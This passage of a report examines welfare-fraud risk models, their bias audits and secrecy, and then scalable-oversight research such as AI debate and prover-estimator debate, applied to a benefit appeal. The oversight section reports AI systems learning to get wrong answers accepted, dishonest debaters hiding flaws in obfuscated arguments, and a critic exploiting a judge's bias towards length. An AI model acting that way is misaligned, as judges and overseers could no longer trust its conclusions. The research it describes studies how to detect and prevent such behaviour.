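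Between June and August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The city also investigated more people than before, while the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model.

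Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so a cut-off that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because a three-month pilot yields few cases for each group.

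The pilot was useful because it revealed faults that tests on old cases had missed. But because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had randomly assigned half the applications to each, it would have known whether the new bias came from the model or from a change in who was applying.

Amsterdam's cooperation with journalists also shows one way to audit a system while protecting people's privacy. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent them only totals. The journalists had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures, but an auditor with legal powers could check the work on site.

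### Britain's advances model

The Advances Model screens requests for early Universal Credit payments. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports how often the model flagged different groups in 2024-25 and how often staff then refused the advance. The department counts a refusal as a correct flag. Each figure below is a ratio to the comparison group, so 2 means twice as often.

| Group | Comparison group | How often flagged | How often flags were correct |
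|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 were 49 times as likely to get a flag, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

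The department treats a result as good if the two ratios move in the same direction. By that test, it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. But flags on couples were correct only a quarter as often as flags on single people, which suggests that the model flags too many couples, even though it flags them slightly less often than single people. Under the same test, the result for non-UK nationals is a concern, even though flags on them were correct about as often as flags on other people. But if the model flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often with about the same precision, it also wrongly flags them at least 2.27 times as often, so it would fail the standard Amsterdam chose.

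The assessment concludes that concerns about unfair treatment are minimal, though the DWP promised to retrain the model. The department's best argument is that a wrong flag did little harm, since the median approved request took only one day longer. But the median doesn't measure the longest delays, and it leaves out eligible people whom staff refused.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department tested. Too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions for it to examine race, sex or disability. Amnesty told MPs that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The department is right not to rely on a questionnaire that most people skipped or only some groups answered, but it could ask a smaller random sample the same questions and follow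 up with those who don't reply.

The DWP also uses its blind random checks to measure overall accuracy, and finds the model 2.9 times better at identifying fraud than a random mixture of flagged and unflagged requests. (It says it combines the two "in equal proportions", which must mean the same fraction of each, because the model could be at most twice as good as a half-and-half mixture.) The design is sound, but the assessment gives only the ratio, which does not show how many flags are wrong. If 1 per cent of all requests were fraudulent, 97 per cent of flags would be wrong. If 10 per cent were fraudulent, 71 per cent of flags would be wrong.

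The savings have been modest. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official says that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025). Fraud on advances has fallen by much more than that since 2020. The letter says the department's controls as a whole indirectly prevented much more fraud, but it does not show how much of that was due to the model.

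In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), and gave none of the figures. The reply is consistent with how the Advances Model works, since the model refers requests to staff who decide whether to pay, not to fraud investigators. But claimants cannot tell from the reply how often that model is wrong.

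A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In 2023 the department had said these reviews used no machine learning. Since a review is not a fraud investigation either, the October answer could stay true no matter how many claims the new model selects. The test would be a good opportunity to choose some claims at random, hide from reviewers which ones the model picked, and publish the results for each group.

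### Registers and secrecy

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that government bodies use. Ms Kerr could use one to find out that a model exists, which she needs to know before she can ask about it. Britain's register had 125 entries when a parliamentary committee reported on it in 2026, and only 11 of the entries listed in February mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. The ministry that runs the register admitted that some systems were missing.

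An entry can also reveal very little. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the register entry from December 2025, withholds 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The withheld information includes the model's inputs, which might help a fraudster. It also includes how many records the department trained the model on and how it cleaned them, and it is harder to see how those details would help.

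Amnesty objects that secrecy cannot be necessary where a model relies on traits such as race or disability, because people cannot change these traits to cheat the system (*Computer Weekly's DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*). But people can misstate their traits on a form, and the DWP says that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. The objection to secrecy is stronger for error rates, because publishing them would not show fraudsters how to cheat.

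The department has not applied the exemption consistently. Currie and Spring found that it fully answered only seven of the 51 information requests they studied. It completed a fairness or equality analysis of the Advances Model in February 2024, then refused two requests for such analyses, and later released that analysis to somebody else who asked in August. Four requesters got documents only after complaining to the information regulator.

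An independent body can examine secret material on the public's behalf. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, visited the DWP and saw classified information about the Advances Model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. The IMA closed the matter. The first assurance is useful, but a model can disadvantage foreigners without using nationality, as the first version of Amsterdam's model did. The IMA may have seen evidence that explains why non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged, but the public cannot weigh any such evidence.

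### Denmark, Sweden and France

In Denmark, Amnesty criticised a model that uses nationality to help find people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of this model involved no fraud. Without a random sample for comparison, that figure cannot show whether the model works, only how often its use led to needless enquiries. The wider Danish system remained in use, and its data unit supplied a third of the country's benefit control cases in 2025.

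In November 2024, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and its partners reported on a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used for parents claiming benefit while caring for a sick child. The model flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others. The journalists' data included parents whom the agency had checked at random, so they had the comparison that was missing in Rotterdam.

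France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, 15 organisations including Amnesty took the matter to court.

### What an audit does for one flagged person

A group disparity can change how much weight Ms Kerr's flag deserves, though it does not by itself make the flag wrong. Suppose that flags on people aged 35 to 44 are correct 25 per cent of the time. By the DWP's ratios, flags on people aged 55 to 65 would be correct about 15 per cent of the time, so a 60-year-old could fairly ask an official to treat her flag as weaker evidence. A non-UK national could not make that argument, because flags on non-UK nationals are correct about as often as flags on UK nationals. She could instead complain that the model leads to more enquiries into non-UK nationals.

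If an audit finds that a model does no better than chance, its flags are not evidence against anyone. A claimant can then challenge a flag without showing that she belongs to a particular group or that her own data were wrong.

None of this invalidates a decision that rests on facts. If an official found a claimant's partner living in her flat, that remains true regardless of how the agency chose which flats to visit. An unlawful selection can still be a wrong in itself. If a model selected a woman for investigation because of her nationality, she may have a discrimination claim even if she was ineligible. Whether a court would also disregard what the investigators found depends on the country's rules of evidence.

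Few claimants could carry out an audit, or wait two years for the documents as the journalists in Rotterdam did. Organisations can share the cost and, like the groups that sued over SyRI, bring a case without finding somebody who knows that a model flagged her. They can also ask for an order to change or stop the model, which is the remedy an audit can best support.

Stopping a model does not reopen old cases, so an agency that learns the model's flags were unreliable should also review the decisions that relied on them, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. It can do this only if it has kept a record of whom the model flagged. Denmark's benefits authority told Amnesty that it continually overwrites this record.

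## Scalable oversight and findings no one can check in full

A judge can learn from an audit how often a model's flags are wrong, but still has to decide Ms Kerr's appeal. If the agency used an AI system that had read every linked record in the country, the judge could not repeat its work. Researchers in scalable oversight study the same problem of how a weaker judge can decide whether to accept a stronger system's conclusion. They mostly want to train AI systems to be honest, because a system rewarded for convincing answers may learn to convince people of false ones. Some of their methods could also help in an appeal, but others depend on conditions that a benefit dispute doesn't meet.

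### When a computer can check the answer

A conclusion can be checkable even when the argument for it is very long. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 1,600 hours a year would need about 30 years to read it. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

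The computer could do this because Lean defines exactly what counts as a valid step. A formal theorem may still not match the informal claim behind it, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, and Lean cannot detect such a mismatch. But checking a theorem's statement takes far less reading than checking its proof.

Nobody has a formal definition of living with a partner. A programmer could write the agency's points table in Lean and prove that Ms Kerr's total is 12, but the proof would show only that the agency had added up the points correctly.

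Some claims fall between these extremes because a person can test them piece by piece against fixed records. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. She picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the AI says to defend the schedule.

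An auditor could test linked records in the same way. If a tenth of the links in a file were wrong, 29 random checks would find at least one bad link 95 per cent of the time, however large the file. If only one link in a million were wrong, she would have to check nearly everything. Extra checks also make it more likely that a good file is rejected, because reviewers make mistakes. If the auditor wrongly failed 2 per cent of good links and rejected a file at the first failure, a perfect file would pass all 29 checks only 56 per cent of the time.

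### How debate works

Most conclusions don't come with a list of requirements to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method for such cases, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do:

1. Both systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, defending their own answer or attacking the other one.
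3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and the systems train on many such debates.

After training, people can ask a system for its answer without holding a debate.

In one example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and another recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. A full comparison would branch into many points like these, but the debate follows a single branch, and each side has reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

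Debate makes some large claims easy to check. Irving and colleagues use it to count prime numbers, and the same method would work on a benefit agency's file. Suppose two systems disagree about how many of a million households receive post for a second adult. Each must give a count for each half of the file. Their totals differ, so their counts must differ for at least one half, and they continue with that half. After 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single household, which the judge can look up.

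In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can settle. If both systems play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Real systems don't play perfectly, so the practical case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

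Irving and colleagues tested debate in a small experiment. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, by revealing a few pixels to a judge program that could not see the rest. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Debate needs evidence like these pixels, which the programs could choose to show but could not alter. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody reveals it.

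### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems under rules like these. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater chose supporting claims that sounded reasonable and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. Enough of these claims together would support the wrong answer, and some would be false, but the dishonest debater didn't know which ones either.

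Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be able to say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge has little basis for telling the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding out where a factor lies, and that is much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would fool a judge, but they found similar arguments about physics much harder to spot.

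A case against Ms Kerr could take this form without anyone intending it. Suppose the agency's conclusion depends on 2,000 statements about linked records, and one wrong link undermines it. An adviser who checks 100 of the statements at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error. The agency could correctly reply that almost every statement is true.

Asking for the whole argument in plain steps may not help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

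### Giving each step a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A system called the prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into supporting claims. Another system, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and predicts whether its estimate is too high or too low. That claim becomes the next question, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. The prover gains most when the estimates are far off and the prover has correctly predicted the direction of the error.

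Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points and the prover gains little from the bad argument, even though the estimator has not found the false claim.

The method works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the supporting claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies:

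P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Ms Kerr's flag depends on all three indicators, because removing any one would take her below the cut-off. The errors could occur in different households, so ρ is 3. If each indicator has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there may be a 30 per cent chance that the model should not have flagged her. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

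Fragile arguments lose even when they are correct, because the method cannot distinguish them from flawed ones. This would help Ms Kerr if the agency had the burden of proof. But if she had to prove that nobody lived with her, and her account depended on every one of ten documents, she could lose even if she was telling the truth.

The prover must also be able to answer all of its supporting claims correctly. Both conditions must almost always hold. If ρ is 3 and the argument is four levels deep, the theorem guarantees that a well-trained prover answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly only if each condition holds for all but about one question in 24,000. Each extra claim per level also raises the bound on the estimator's work roughly eightfold.

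An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

### Patterns in data too large to read

Debate tests arguments, but a risk model has usually learned its pattern from thousands of past cases, with no argument to test. Christiano proposed another method, called imitative generalisation, for knowledge that comes from data. People judge a written hypothesis, and a machine measures how well it fits a dataset that nobody could read in full.

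Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives an example using photographs of dogs. Every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. A model could therefore learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky standing on grass. Describing a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf fits the photographs equally well, and people find that description much more plausible.

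The method looks for the written hypothesis Z with the highest value of:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

If an agency used it, x would be one household's record and y would be what officials found there. Prior(Z) is how likely people think hypothesis Z is before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is how likely they think the finding is for that household if Z is true, and the sum runs over all past cases. A person has to consider only one household at a time. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, apply them to the whole dataset and search for the best hypothesis. People then use that hypothesis to judge new cases, and another model can learn to imitate those judgements.

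Suppose people give a prior probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that post for a second adult suggests a partner, and 0.0001 to the hypothesis that a reference number ending in 7 does. On 1,000 past cases, the sum is −500 for the post and −495 for the reference number, so the reference number fits slightly better. Adding the log of the prior gives −502.3 for the post and −504.2 for the reference number, so the post hypothesis scores higher.

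If the average fit stayed the same over 10,000 cases, the reference number would come out ahead by about 43. The reason might be that one office issues those numbers and investigates more of its claimants. The pattern would then be real but would not be evidence about partners. The method cannot correct for how officials chose whom to investigate unless the hypothesis accounts for this.

This method would help Ms Kerr somewhat, because the agency would have to rely on a sentence she could dispute. If the winning hypothesis was that a second adult's post suggests a partner, she could point out that the adult might be a relative. But prejudice affects what people find plausible, so a hypothesis about single mothers might get a high prior for bad reasons.

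Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard, and words may be a poor way to convey what a model has learned, for example about how proteins fold. She suggests that debate might help people use a text too long to read. Another option is to replace the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts do, but then someone has to check that the notes are true.

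Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built something similar for puzzles about numbers and sets, which are much simpler than a country's benefit records. A language model proposed hypotheses in words, and the program weighted them by their fit to the examples and by a prior estimated from people's judgements. Using this prior made the program generalise more like people and improved its average accuracy.

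### Experiments where the judge cannot see the text

Many experiments on debate have used questions about a long text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Early versions with only one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes longer debates in which people quoted the text as evidence and the judge could question them. Judges were more accurate after these debates than after hearing from one adviser.

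In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI systems also helped judges who could not see the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had more mixed results the same year. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take such results to suggest that some of the benefit comes from finding the right passage, not from checking the answer better. Help finding the passage would still be useful in an appeal, where the judge may have seen only a small part of the data.

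### Results from 2025 and 2026

Two later studies gave human judges either a debate or a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 and recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific topics that few people know about and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief.

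| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a lone adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a lone adviser did not. However, judges in Carro and colleagues' study chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, and 42 per cent of the judges were still wrong after the debate. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

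The lone adviser matters for appeals because a claimant would face one if the agency had an AI system and the claimant did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue for the wrong one were correct only 49.3 per cent of the time afterwards. When judges started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, 74.7 per cent changed their minds. A persuasive adviser can therefore move judges towards either answer, and they cannot tell in advance whether the adviser is right.

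Carro and colleagues found less consistent results with AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A tribunal should not assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helps people.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps AI judges. One system answered a coding or logic problem, and another, the critic, could agree or disagree with the answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its criticisms. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to report that the critic disagreed without checking whether it was right. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human judge could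 make the same mistake by summarising both sides without checking either.

Style can also influence judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or adding jargon or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only debates in which the rewriting changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. It also had too few judges to establish the effect of any single technique.

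Training can teach systems to use such tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room for complicated points.

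### A debate over Ms Kerr's flag

Suppose the tribunal lets two equally capable AI systems read all the linked data about Ms Kerr, while the judge sees only what they quote. One system represents the agency and argues that a partner lives with her, and the other represents Ms Kerr and argues that nobody does.

The agency's system cites the water reading, the car and the post, and adds that officials found a partner in 30 of the last 50 households with the same three records. Ms Kerr's system quotes the case log, which records that officials visited all 50 after a tip-off. The judge checks a few of the log's entries and gives the figure little weight, because nobody had reported Ms Kerr.

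Her system then quotes the meter readings, which show that her water use was just as low before the man's post began to arrive, so there is no sign that a second adult moved in. The agency's system suggests that he works away during the week. Her system replies that he is Ms Kerr's brother and has the same surname, but a husband might share her surname too.

By this point the systems agree about nearly everything in the file and disagree about who the man is.

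| Claim | What could settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 similar households had a partner | The log showing why officials chose them | The agency |
| Water use did not rise when the post began | Dated meter readings | The water company and the agency |
| The man is her brother | Their birth certificates | Ms Kerr and the public register |
| He lives abroad | His lease | Her brother |

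The judge asks for the birth certificates and the lease. The debate has narrowed hundreds of facts to one question, but the linked data were not enough to settle it. An official could have got this far by asking Ms Kerr about the post at the start. Debate would be more useful if the agency had a long list of weak indicators and nobody knew which to ask about.

### What an appeal could borrow

Tribunals could adopt the practice of checking quotations. If a system's finding is that a second adult receives post at the flat, the judge should be able to open the entry behind it and see the adult's name, the date and the source. An exact quotation can still come from the record of someone else with the same name.

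Accurate quotations can also mislead if they leave something out. The other side needs access to the same file so that it can quote what is missing. Ms Kerr could not search hundreds of records herself, but an AI advocate could search them for facts that point the other way, test how much each link matters and tell her which documents to find. If the agency had to keep part of the file secret, the advocate might have to examine it without telling her what it contained, as special advocates do.

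The advocate might not need a full debate. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave judges nearly all of its benefit, and that further replies made no measurable difference. A tribunal could start by asking the advocate for one short criticism of the agency's case, with a link to every record it cites. Both sides should have the same word limit.

A weak advocate might not help much. If the agency paid for the best available system and Ms Kerr used a free chatbot, the two sides would not have the equally matched advocates that debate relies on. The tribunal could give both sides the same system, provided that it kept their conversations separate.

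### What does not carry over

In the reading experiments, both debaters could see the text, but an agency owns its data and can decide what to release. Winson reports in *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP* that the DWP gave a requester redacted copies of its data protection impact assessments and withheld the rest to protect crime prevention. The Information Commissioner upheld the refusal, and the requester appealed to a tribunal. An advocate who can quote only what the agency chooses to release cannot expose a misleading selection, so disclosure rules have to come before the debate.

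Ms Kerr has the advantage on private facts, though, because she knows who lives with her and neither system has that information. If she has no documents to prove it, the two systems are arguing about a fact that neither can check. A dishonest claimant could lie to her advocate, and the advocate might be unable to tell.

A method that is right on average can also be wrong about her. One mistaken verdict among thousands does little harm when people use debate to train a system, but in an appeal it can leave a family without its income. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions. A method that was right in 99 per cent of appeals could still be wrong about every claimant who gets post for a relative abroad, if such claimants made up 1 per cent of the total.

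Zhang and colleagues limit the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the AI says, but only if someone first supplies a limit on how often a false claim can pass each check. The conference organiser can calculate that limit because she picks at random from a fixed list, but an official cannot calculate in the same way how often a home visit would miss a hidden partner.

### AI help in real appeals

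An AI advocate would have to match a good human adviser. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* cites a report that found lawyers unnecessary at benefit tribunals but described trained welfare rights advisers as "helpful and often essential". It also cites research from 2018 in which people who had represented themselves, many of them unwell at the time, mostly found the process complex and intimidating. An AI system could help such people put their papers in order, but that is different from sitting beside them at a hearing.

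Tribunals already deal with people who use AI to prepare their cases. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* describes a British tax case in which the judge warned that AI could produce "inaccurate or even fictitious information or references". The taxpayer had no legal training, so the tribunal did not consider him highly culpable, but people without lawyers are still responsible for what they submit. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada's guidance for benefit appeals also tells people that they must make sure their information is accurate. *The Social Security Tribunal’s use of AI* states that the tribunal's own members do not use AI to analyse evidence or make decisions.

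These rules leave the checking to the person least able to do it. Citing an invented court ruling could damage Ms Kerr's credibility, and she may not know where to check that a ruling exists. A tribunal could supply a tool that links every reference to the original ruling, much as the debaters in the reading experiments had to quote from their text.

British institutions are considering AI mainly for other tasks. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Digitisation report* (2026) proposes it for sorting cases, reviewing documents, managing evidence and scheduling. A minister said in April 2026 that the DWP did not use generative AI to directly help people make benefit claims, according to UK Parliament. Faster document review could help claimants if they had the same tools as the agency.

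A tribunal could test whether AI help leads to better decisions by offering an AI adviser to a random half of appellants who would otherwise have no help, and comparing the results with those of people who have a welfare rights adviser. It should also have somebody thoroughly investigate a sample of the cases, because helping ineligible people win would raise the success rate too.
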